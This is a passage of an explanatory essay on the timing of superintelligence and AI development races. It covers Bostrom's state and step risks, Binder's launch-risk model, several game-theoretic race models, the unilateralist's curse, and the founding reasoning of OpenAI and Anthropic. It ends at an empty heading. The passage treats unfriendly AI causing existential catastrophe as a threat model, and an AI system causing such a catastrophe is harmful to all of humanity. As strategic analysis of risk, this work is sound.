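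In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom returned to the question. He treated the dangers of waiting mostly as state risks, which grow with the length of the wait, and the launch as a step risk, which comes from the transition itself. Rushing a transition does not necessarily make it safer, just as crossing a minefield twice as fast does not halve the danger. He now noted that the arguments for hurrying assume that superintelligence is equally risky whenever it arrives, and he gave reasons to expect the risk to fall over several decades. Most of the best ideas for controlling a superintelligence were less than about ten years old, so a few more decades might bring many more. Societies might also become more cooperative and better at thinking about unlikely disasters.

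He thought the present state risk was low, with an existential catastrophe very unlikely within ten years if technology stayed as it was. Ten more years of preparation, however, might make the later step much safer. He therefore thought the speed of progress mattered mainly because it affected how well prepared humanity would be. On the impersonal view, he thought faster progress in computer hardware was probably bad, though large enough dangers from other sources could reverse this. On the person-affecting view, he still favoured speed.

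*Superintelligence 27*, a post for an online group reading the book, includes an objection from Kenzi Amodei, who used the "Great Filter" to question the judgement that state risk is low. We see no sign of other civilisations spreading through space, so something must usually stop matter from becoming a civilisation that spreads. If that obstacle lies ahead of us, ordinary technological civilisation may be much more dangerous than it looks. Unfriendly AI is a poor candidate for the obstacle, because it might itself spread through space, and we would see that too. The argument is a fair reason to widen the range of estimates, but it is weak evidence for any particular hazard rate, since the obstacle may equally lie behind us, perhaps at the origin of life.

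### Binder's model

Bostrom gave the considerations but no rule for when to stop waiting. Damon Binder supplied one in his 2021 post *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. He assumed that humanity can build a superintelligence at any time and that humanity's only aim is to maximise its chance of a very good future. If the system is friendly, humanity gets that future and is safe from then on, but otherwise it goes extinct.

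Write b for the background hazard rate, the yearly chance of extinction from everything except the launch. If b is constant, the chance that humanity is still there after t years is exp(−bt). Write p for the launch risk, and suppose that research reduces it by a constant proportion k each year, so that a risk starting at p₀ has fallen to p₀ × exp(−kt) after t years. To reach the good future, humanity has to survive the wait and then launch successfully:

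chance of a good future = exp(−bt) × (1 − p).

Now consider waiting slightly longer. The cost, per year, is b × (1 − p), the chance that some other catastrophe strikes multiplied by the chance that a launch would have gone well. The gain is k × p, the amount by which the launch risk falls. Differentiating the formula gives the same two terms:

rate of change = exp(−bt) × [kp − b(1 − p)].

Waiting helps as long as the bracket is positive. It reaches zero when kp = b(1 − p), which rearranges to

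p = b / (b + k).

Since p only falls, the bracket changes from positive to negative once, and that is the best moment to launch. The risk at that moment is the largest launch risk humanity should accept, because waiting is better while the risk is higher, and each further year of waiting loses more than it gains once the risk is lower.

In Binder's example, the launch risk falls by 10% a year and the background hazard is 0.1% a year. The formula gives 0.001 / 0.101, or about 1%. With a background hazard of 1% a year, it gives 0.01 / 0.11, or about 9%. (If the launch risk falls by exactly 10% each year, k is about 0.105 instead of 0.1, and the answers become 0.9% and 8.7%.) Binder wrote that he was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and he called any such estimate very speculative.

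| Yearly fall in launch risk (k) | Risk to accept if b = 0.1% | Risk to accept if b = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.1% | 50% |
| 3% | 3.2% | 25% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 30% | 0.3% | 3.2% |

The risk to accept depends only on the ratio of b to k. The starting risk affects how long to wait, but not the risk to accept. If the launch risk starts at 50%, k is 10% and b is 0.1%, humanity should wait about 39 years, which gives it a 95% chance of a good future. If b is 1%, it should wait only 17 years, and the chance is 77%. Launching at once would give a 50% chance in both cases.

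In the first of these cases, launching too early is worse than launching too late. Launching 20 years before the best moment lowers the chance of a good future from 95% to 91%, while launching 20 years after it lowers the chance only to 94%. Someone who thinks the background hazard is low but isn't sure how fast safety is improving should therefore lean towards waiting.

Bostrom's judgement that a catastrophe within ten years was very unlikely fits the table's column for a hazard of 0.1% a year much better than the column for 1%. A hazard of 0.1% a year adds up to about 1% over a decade and 10% over a century, while 1% a year adds up to nearly 10% and 63%. With k at 10%, the lower hazard suggests accepting a risk of about 1%. Someone who expects engineered pandemics to become much easier to cause might reasonably accept a higher risk.

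On the person-affecting view, ordinary deaths also count towards b. About 0.75% of people now alive die each year. Adding this to a background hazard of 0.1% gives 0.85%, which raises the acceptable risk from 1% to about 8%. Bostrom's 2026 paper analyses this trade-off much more fully. Binder similarly noted that governments may fear for their own survival more than for humanity's and so accept a higher launch risk.

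### Does the model always launch?

Binder concluded that if the background hazard always stays above some minimum, however small, humanity should eventually launch its superintelligence, however dangerous that is. Humanity can't survive such a hazard forever, so it has no chance of the good future if it never launches, and launching is better if it offers any chance at all.

The model's conclusion is hard to accept in the extreme case where safety research has stopped working and the launch risk is stuck at 99%. With k at zero, the formula gives a maximum acceptable risk of 100%, so humanity should launch today, even if the background hazard were one in a million a year and humanity could otherwise expect to last another million years on average. This follows because Binder assumes the good future is worth incomparably more than everything before it, and so gives no weight to what comes before,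 including a million years of ordinary human life.

I think the conclusion comes mostly from two assumptions. The first is that the hazard never fades. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that it could rise for a time and then fall, as richer societies become willing to give up more for safety. Suppose the background hazard is 0.1% a year now and halves every 50 years. The total remaining risk is then about 7%, so humanity has a 93% chance of surviving it without a superintelligence. The second assumption is that surviving without a superintelligence isn't a success. If a long future without one can also be very good, then a launch risk that stays at 30% is never worth taking, because launching offers a 70% chance of a good future and refusing offers 93%.

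Part of the conclusion holds up. A civilisation that never lowers its yearly risk of destruction will not last, so anyone who wants to refuse superintelligence for good needs another way to make civilisation safe. The model includes no other way, so the civilisation in it always launches a superintelligence.

### The other assumptions

Binder left out futures worse than extinction, but they are easy to add. If an unfriendly AI would produce a future as bad as the good one is good, a failed launch does twice as much harm and the acceptable risk halves, to about 0.5% instead of 1% in his example. The acceptable risk would also fall if the friendly AI reduced the background hazard without ending it.

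The answer depends more on how safety improves. If the launch risk falls by a constant proportion each year, going from 50% to 25% takes as long as going from 2% to 1%. If it instead falls by one percentage point a year until it reaches zero, each year of waiting gains a full point and loses b × (1 − p), which is less than a point even when b is 1%. Humanity should then wait until the risk is zero, whereas under the proportional assumption it should launch at 9%. I find the proportional assumption more plausible at low risks, because the last few points are probably harder to remove than the first few. It's less plausible at high risks if Nesov was right that partial understanding hardly helps.

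Progress could also come in jumps. If the launch risk stayed at 30% for 20 years and a discovery then cut it to 2%, someone comparing only this year with next year would see no gain from waiting and would launch, with a 70% chance of success. Waiting for the discovery would give a 96% chance, assuming a background hazard of 0.1% a year. Binder acknowledged in a footnote that the year-by-year comparison can miss a later improvement like this. But nobody can count on the discovery, and a team could wait for it forever.

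A pause reduces the risk only if people make progress on safety during it. Bostrom had observed in his book that the years before superintelligence may not matter much in themselves, compared with how much progress people make on controlling it and how skilled they are when they launch it. A decade in which nobody works on safety would leave k near zero. A decade-long ban might do the same if it left researchers with no advanced systems to study and Goertzel was right that they would learn mostly by experiment.

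Both rates therefore depend partly on what people choose to do. Bostrom's book recommends "differential technological development", slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), a later study of the same trade-off, also recommends it, along with work on AI safety and governance. Better vaccines lower b, and better safety research raises k. Either change reduces the launch risk that humanity should accept and improves its chance of a good future, so it is worth making even if people disagree about the current values of b and k.

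Finally, Binder's humanity acts as one. It can wait 39 years because nobody else will launch in the meantime. A single developer has to add the danger from its rivals to the cost of waiting. Let r be the yearly chance that a rival launches first, and q the risk that the rival's AI causes a catastrophe. Each year of waiting now also costs r × (q − p), because the rival's riskier launch might replace the developer's own. Setting the costs equal to the gain gives

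p = (b + rq) / (b + k + r).

With no rival, r is zero and the formula reduces to Binder's. Suppose b is still 0.1% and k is still 10%, and a rival's AI would be 70% likely to cause a catastrophe. If the rival has a 1% chance of launching each year, the risk to accept rises from 1% to about 7%. If it has a 10% chance, the risk to accept rises to about 35%. This calculation still treats r as fixed, although a rival who sees the developer preparing to launch at a 35% risk has a reason to launch sooner.

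## Models of a race between developers, 2013 to 2026

The formula for a developer with a rival took the rival's speed and carelessness as fixed. But each developer decides how careful to be partly by guessing what the others will do, so the launch risk is a result of the race as well as an input to it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates that risk in a simple model, which later authors have extended. The paper began as a technical report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and appeared in a journal in 2016.

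### Trading safety for speed

In this model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, the launch risk, and otherwise succeeds. Once a team has won, the other teams' precautions don't affect this risk.

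Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the rival. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't care who succeeds, and at an enmity of 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ sets how much teams can differ in ability. If µ is large, the extra speed a team gains by cutting corners rarely changes who wins. If µ is close to zero, the winner depends only on how many precautions each team skips, and the teams take none at all.

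Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own choice alone. Two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 that don't know either team's capability each have a 50% chance of winning if both take full precautions, and the winner's AI is sure to be safe. But if one team cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5%, and its chance of winning safely rises from 50% to about 54%. The other team has the same reason to cut, and both keep cutting until they reach 0.5. They stop there because a further cut of 0.1 would again raise a team's chance of winning to 59.5% but lower its chance of winning safely from 25% to about 24%. The launch risk is then 50%, and each team is as likely to win as before but half as likely to win safely.

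The same reasoning gives the general formula. Suppose all n teams have safety s and one of them lowers its own by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning in a rival's place is worth es to it, so its expected payoff rises by εes/µ. But it would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and those wins are now less safe, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(en).

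The paper also solves the case where each team knows only its own capability and the case where every team knows every team's capability. In the table, x is a team's own capability and Δ is the gap in capability between the top two teams. Safety can't go above 1.

| What the teams know | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en, otherwise 0 |
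| Only their own | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − µn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if µ < en − e + 1, otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
| Everyone's | Δ/e for the best team | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ < e, otherwise 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) |

When teams know only their own capability, the least capable teams take the most risk. Its own low safety can harm a team only if it wins, and a weak team seldom wins. In the two-team example, a team with a capability of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.4, and one with a capability of 0.2 chooses 0.1. The more capable team wins, and its launch risk averages two thirds.

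When every team's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, but the size of its lead limits how careful it can be. Suppose it leads by 0.2 and enmity is 1. If it chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.3, and would rather do that than lose. The leader is secure only at a safety level of 0.2, where the second team would have to take no precautions to win. So the leader launches with an 80% risk. If enmity were 0.5, losing would matter less to the second team, and the leader could choose a safety level of 0.4.

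The formulas give these chances of disaster for a few cases:

| Teams | µ | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Only own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More enmity always makes disaster more likely. More teams usually do too, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is large. With µ = 10 and an enmity of 1, the risk is 1.3% with two teams but 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and five teams are unlikely to all be weak.

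In the paper's model, the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The authors thought AI research in 2013 was close to this condition, since organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would work. As teams learn more, those that find themselves behind or only narrowly ahead have a reason to take more risks.

Armstrong and colleagues suggested reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging projects. Mergers would also reduce the number of teams. They also suggested steering research towards methods that reward risk-taking less. They were more doubtful about secrecy, because teams that hide their progress find it harder to trust each other.

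The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that each team knows exactly how safe its AI is and that each point of safety a team adds always reduces its speed by a point. Yudkowsky's experience in 2002 is a reason to doubt the first assumption. If both teams' AIs in the first example were only half as safe as the teams believed, the teams would make the same choices, but the true risk would be 75% instead of 50%. The second assumption seems about right for safety work that brings in no customers, but it may be too pessimistic for some other kinds, since customers also want an AI that does what they ask.

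### Luck and information

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score is certain to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, model a race between two states in which a higher score only makes a state more likely to win. The effect of a lead depends on what they call the "decisiveness" of the race. With a decisiveness of 1, a state that is ahead by 0.2 has a 55% chance of winning, and with a decisiveness of 20 it has a 98% chance. The 2013 model is the extreme case, in which decisiveness is infinite.

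In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, learning a rival's capability has two opposite effects. States compete less if they find they are far apart, but cut their precautions sharply if they find they are close. The first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, so in most of their races, making capabilities public is safer than leaving each state to know only its own. They cite the atomic bomb as a real case in which ignorance about a rival drove a race. Albert Einstein, who had urged the American government to study the bomb, later wrote that he would have done nothing for it if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

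Whether secrecy is safer depends on how much luck matters in AI research. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be decisive when the new technology extends an existing one, and less so when researchers have to search widely for an idea that works. The older warning about information may therefore still hold if superintelligence comes mainly from enlarging present systems, but openness about capabilities looks safer if it needs a new idea.

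They also dropped the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. The more the loser's carelessness can contribute to a disaster, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each state then leaves some of the safety work to the other.

### Careful teams that don't want to race

In the 2013 model, teams with no enmity take full precautions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that good intentions are not enough if teams can misjudge the danger. It considered a group whose members all want what is best for everyone, where any member can take a step that affects them all. If each acts on its own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best, because one overly optimistic member is enough.

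Suppose five careful teams could each launch an AI that would be too dangerous, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the launch worthwhile. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one team launches is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With twenty such teams it is 88%. To bring the chance for five teams down to 10%, each would have to cut its chance of error to about 2%. If the teams all rely on the same evidence and make the same mistakes, the group's chance of error stays closer to 10%, but no team can then correct another.

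In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) compares the problem to an auction, where the winner has often overpaid because everyone else valued the item less. A sensible bidder therefore bids below their own estimate, and a team that is ready to launch can reason in a similar way. Suppose that before anyone studied the question, the launch was as likely to be a good idea as a bad one, and that each of five teams judges correctly 90% of the time. If one team favours launching and the other four have studied the question and decided against it, the odds are 729 to 1 that the launch is a mistake. This calculation applies only if the other teams could have launched. If they held back only because they had nothing to launch, the team can't infer anything from their inaction.

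Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which discourages members of a group from acting alone, and they describe three ways to apply it. The EA Forum's wiki entry on the unilateralist's curse lists some practical versions. The group can adopt a procedure for deciding together, its members can discuss the matter before anyone acts, or they can adopt a norm of deferring to what the others believe or do. In the example, requiring three of the five teams to agree would reduce the chance of a mistaken launch from 41% to under 1%, and a majority would still approve a good launch 99% of the time. Requiring all five to agree would block 41% of good launches.

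*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay defending people who act alone, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history gives no clear support to their principle of conformity. That is a fair objection to conformity as a general habit, because people who ignored the consensus have often been right. It has less force for launching a superintelligence, because nobody could correct a launch that killed everyone the way others can correct a scientist who defends an unpopular theory and is wrong.

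The curse also means that a team should launch only if its estimated risk is below break-even by some margin, and the margin should be larger if more teams are able to launch. A team that estimates its risk as just below break-even has probably made some errors, and it is more likely to be the first ready to launch if those errors were optimistic.

### When a state would rather pause

Opponents of a halt to superintelligence often argue that states can't risk one, because whichever state stops will lose to the one that continues. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests this argument with a model of two states, a frontrunner and a laggard. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for such a halt, and the paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

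In the 2013 model, a disaster is at most as bad as the worst kind of defeat. Roussel and colleagues remove that limit. A state gets 1 for winning safely and 1 − A if its rival wins safely, where A is the winner's advantage. Every state loses C in a catastrophe, and C has no upper limit. Each state either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its system completely safe, which slows it down but still allows it to win.

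A final quantity, σ, represents uncertainty about the technology. When σ is small, a slight lead almost decides who wins. A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by exp(B), where B = (1 − s)/σ and s = 0.85 is the safety level of a racing state. With σ = 0.1, this raises the chance of winning from 50% to 82% for a state that is level with its rival.

Write L for a state's chance of losing if both states do the same thing. If its rival pauses, the state prefers to pause as long as

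C ≥ [A/(1 − s)] × [1 − exp(−B)] × L − 1.

If its rival races, it still prefers to pause as long as

C ≥ [sA/(1 − s)] × [exp(B) − 1] × L − 1.

With σ = 0.1, a winner-takes-all contest (A = 1) and two equal states, these thresholds come to about 1.6 and 8.9. The paper names four "strategic worlds" according to which outcomes are stable. In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, a mutual pause is stable but so is a mutual race, so each state pauses only if it expects the other to. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. The formulas place the boundaries as follows, with the gap measured on the same scale as safety:

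| Gap between the states | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | none | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | none | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | C below 1.4 | none | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

A catastrophe therefore doesn't have to be astronomically bad for a selfish state to prefer a pause. If two states are equal, it only has to be nine times as bad as a safe victory would be good, counting a safe defeat as zero. A government that saw a 15% risk of losing its whole population could easily put C above nine. Pausing becomes easier still if the winner's advantage is smaller or there is more uncertainty. If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the thresholds for equal states fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

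The weak point is the 15% risk from racing, which Roussel and colleagues chose as a figure between survey results. Median estimates of the chance of human extinction are often around 5%. In a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes about as bad as extinction. In an earlier survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. These surveys covered AI in general, not the extra danger when a state races instead of pausing. If racing brought the same gain in speed but only a 5% risk, the thresholds for equal states would rise from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 6.8 and 32. A government that doubts the danger may therefore race even if it considers a catastrophe terrible.

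The paper adds that governments act on the danger they perceive, and that this perception is growing. It cites open letters by scientists, the founding of government AI safety institutes and a 2023 poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat worried that AI might cause human extinction. This evidence shows that more people take the danger seriously, but it doesn't show what value of C a government would act on. The model also assumes that a pause is perfectly safe and that the states decide only once whether to pause.

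Subversion is the most worrying of the four for a careful leader, because the leader's caution gives the laggard an opening. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which analyses another model of two competing states, suggests that the danger is sometimes limited. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up.

### Racing for a prize with a negative value

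Unlike states, companies can be numerous and can be merged, funded or regulated. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, if the same resources are spread over more firms, each firm spends a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

Once there are more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

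In an invented example, AGI is worth 1 to the firm that builds it safely, a catastrophe costs every firm 3, and the risk of catastrophe is 30%. The firm that builds AGI can expect 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so a firm with no rivals would not build it. But if four other firms are going to build it anyway, a fifth can expect −0.9 if it stays out, and 0.2 × 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.76 if it joins and has a one-in-five chance of winning. It is better off joining, although all five would be better off if nobody raced.

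The loss from the catastrophe is the same 0.9 whether the firm joins or stays out, so it does not affect the decision. This is the central point of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). In ordinary business, a firm that faces a risky and irreversible investment has good reason to wait, because it alone bears the loss from a mistake. When a failure would ruin all the competitors equally, a firm cannot protect itself by waiting.

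The cancellation is exact only if the firm's decision doesn't affect the risk. If joining raised the risk from 30% to 35%, the fifth firm would expect 0.2 × 0.65 − 1.05 = −0.92 and would do slightly better to stay out. Its decision could also matter if other firms would follow its example. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm that can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety gives its competitors a reason to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Bueno de Mesquita says this may be why some companies call for regulation that would bind them as well.

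In their model, giving each firm more computing power and other resources always brings AGI closer. If there are few enough firms for AGI to be worth having, the extra resources also make it safer, but above that number they make it more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous when few firms are competing. The authors favour having fewer competitors and giving each enough support to pursue both speed and safety, and they see a possible role for a cautious public project.

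### If nobody has to win outright

All these models assume a single winner, which can make their estimates of the risk too low or too high. In the first example, each of the two teams has a launch risk of 50%. If the loser launches its own AI afterwards, and the winner's AI doesn't prevent this or protect anyone from it, the chance that both launches are safe is only 25%. But teams that can do well in second place have less to fear from losing. Cutting enmity from 1 to 0.5 in that example is enough to make both teams choose complete safety.

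*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race with no winner. Two firms improve their technology at the same speed until they stop, and each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster could end all profits for both. Once both have stopped, that risk ends and they keep what they have. The paper's question comes from statements by the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 that they would prefer to slow down if everyone else did.

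Fudenberg and Koh show that if each firm can see at once when the other stops, there is an upper limit on how far they will race. The limit is the point where a firm would stop if it always believed its rival was about to stop. Such a firm continues as long as the proportional gain in profit from pulling ahead is greater than the hazard rate. If another month of work would raise its profits by 8% at a 5% risk of disaster, it continues, and if the risk is 10%, it stops. The firms in the model go no further than this, because at that point either can stop, knowing that the other will see it and stop too. There is also a lower limit, which is where a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress.

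In one of the paper's illustrations, the total chance of disaster is about 44% at the lower limit, which a firm accepts even with no real competition, and 78% at the upper limit. The values used are not estimates for AI, but they show how much a firm may risk when all it can lose is its own profits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the danger a firm imposes on others from the contest with rivals. Merging all the developers into one would remove the contest, but the merged company would still have too little reason to protect everyone else.

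If news of a stop arrives late, the firm that stopped first falls behind while the danger continues. With long enough delays, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. With short delays, the firms go only slightly past the upper limit on average, each hoping that the other will stop first.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, distrust does more damage than delay. Each firm thinks its rival might be "crazy", meaning that it will never stop. In their numerical example, if news takes an average of two units of time to arrive, both firms are sure to race to disaster when each believes the other is less than about 9% likely to be rational. Between 9% and 17%, they may stop at once or race forever. Above 17%, the chance that two rational firms race forever shrinks quickly, and at 50% it is at most about 4%.

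This is encouraging, because 17% is not much trust. But the example makes stopping very attractive, because the hazard is high and firms keep their profits if they stop. Two firms that stop together get more than eight times what they would get by racing. Where developers disagree about the hazard, a firm that never stops may be acting rationally because it thinks the danger is small.

Faster news of whether the other firm has stopped can make things worse. If each firm thinks the other is about 8% likely to be rational, they can agree to stop on a fixed date as long as the news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive. If it arrives sooner, each firm prefers to keep going until it has seen the other stop, and the agreement fails. Neither firm is willing to stop first unless the delay is less than about 0.6 units. Partial monitoring could therefore be worse than very little, at least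 between firms that barely trust each other.

The paper's conclusion considers the case where some of the danger remains after both firms stop, for instance because the systems they have already built stay in use. Part of the risk is then a state risk. Stopping gains a firm less safety, so its decision to stop depends on how fast the danger grows with further progress. If the danger is severe but no longer rising, the firms have no reason to stop. A higher level of danger can even prolong the race, because they have less left to lose.

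The results also depend on the assumption that a firm that stops cannot start again. If firms can restart, the threat of resuming might persuade both to stop early, but it might also keep them racing past the upper limit. This case is more realistic, since a company that pauses its training can restart it whenever it likes. Fudenberg and Koh are still working on it.

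## Companies founded to build it before someone worse, 2015 to 2025

Race models take the competitors as given, so they leave out the decision to found one. People who feared unfriendly AI founded two of today's leading AI companies, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Much as Legg had in 2008, they reasoned that others would build a powerful AI whatever happened, so careful people should be building one too. They were comparing a careful builder with a careless one, but whether to start a company depends on how the world would differ if the careful builder stayed out.

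### Altman's email

In May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. The email became public through a lawsuit Musk later brought, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which the technology would belong to the world through some kind of non-profit. Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation.

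Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. Nobody can stop the development of AI.
2. Whoever builds it first will have a large influence on how it turns out.
3. The new project would use that influence better than Google.
4. The new project has a real chance of being first.
5. Its entry won't make the other developers faster or more careless.

Altman states or comes close to stating the first four premises in his email. He did not mention the fifth, and the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

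Yudkowsky had made the first claim in 2001. Even if it is true, people who can't stop a technology may be able to delay it, and a few years' delay is valuable if the launch risk is falling. Altman did want regulation. He told Musk that the project would "aggressively support all regulation", and he had argued for it publicly in posts reprinted in *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts*. But by June he planned to hold back a letter on regulation until the lab was under way, according to Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. That may have been good tactics, but it meant entering the field before asking for limits on it.

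The third step soon caused trouble among the founders. Musk worried that Demis Hassabis, who led Google's DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". In September 2017, two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, told Musk they shared this worry, but that the structure he was demanding could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They also told Altman they had not been able to fully trust his judgement. Musk broke off the discussion the same day. He later started his own company, xAI. Hagy (2023) described him and Altman as agreeing that AI could wipe out humanity and racing each other to build a safe superintelligence.

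In an email quoted in *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman*, Brockman hoped that OpenAI would enter the field "as a neutral group" and shift the conversation towards humanity winning. Neutrality is hard to maintain because any founder can see the earlier founders as "someone worse" and start another company, which gives the next founder one more competitor to distrust.

Being first is also expensive. OpenAI began as a non-profit but later said its structure had to change to attract the capital it needed. Sutskever and Brockman admitted in their 2017 email that they had not pressed the question of who would control an AGI because the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their decisions.

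### The promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that developers close to AGI might race each other and leave too little time to make their systems safe, a danger that its own entry might make worse. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI did not simply campaign for safety from outside because it thought it needed to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have enough effect.

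A promise like this could do a lot of good. In the 2013 race model, with µ at 1, enmity at 0.5 and no team's capability known, going from three teams to two cuts the chance of disaster from 33% to zero. But OpenAI decides for itself which projects are careful enough and how close they are to success. Two careful companies could each make the promise and still race to the end if each believed it was slightly ahead. The suggested trigger also applies to each project separately. If two companies each have an independent 40% chance of success within two years, neither meets it, although the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%.

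OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. The clause was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, and OpenAI has not announced that any rival has triggered it. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. Such cooperation is much less than the promise to stop competing with a rival, which he doesn't repeat. He neither mentions the Charter nor withdraws it.

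Other commitments have fared worse. OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured into a for-profit company, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). It had also promised a fifth of its secured computing power to a team working on aligning superhuman AI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024 and, according to press reports, had not kept the promise.

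### Anthropic's case for being near the front

Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI but gave a different reason for entering. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that AI might transform the world within about ten years, with a greater than 10% chance of broadly human-level systems in that time, and that nobody knows how to train very powerful systems to behave well. The company might have preferred a transition lasting centuries, but "we have to prepare for the outcomes we anticipate". The paper does not claim that Anthropic has to be first.

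The next step is that safety researchers need the most capable models, and Anthropic gave several reasons for this:

- Some of the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models, for instance a debate between two AIs that helps a person judge which is right.
- Researchers need to see how a method's results change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, it will take large models to prove it.

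It added that researchers need to retrain a model and examine its inner workings, which they can't do through another company's ordinary customer interface. So somebody who cares about safety has to run a company that builds such models.

This is a better argument than Altman's because it names a specific benefit a careful company could bring even if it never won. Anthropic also acknowledged that its research might speed up dangerous technologies, but said that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on outdated systems. It described this as a balancing act and did not estimate the size of either effect. Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher, complained in his notes on *Core Views on AI Safety* that Anthropic had not discussed how its actions would affect other labs, or the "enormous net incentives to accelerate" that its founders, funders and staff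 would face.

Anthropic planned for three cases. If making AI safe turns out to be easy, the company matters less, since catastrophe was unlikely anyway. If it is hard but possible, the company's research could be decisive. If it is close to impossible, the company's job is to prove that and warn the world's institutions, so that they can prevent anyone from building dangerous systems. The plan is weakest in the third case, because Anthropic would have to warn against its own products and the warning might come very late. The company cautioned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists.

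### The pledge to pause

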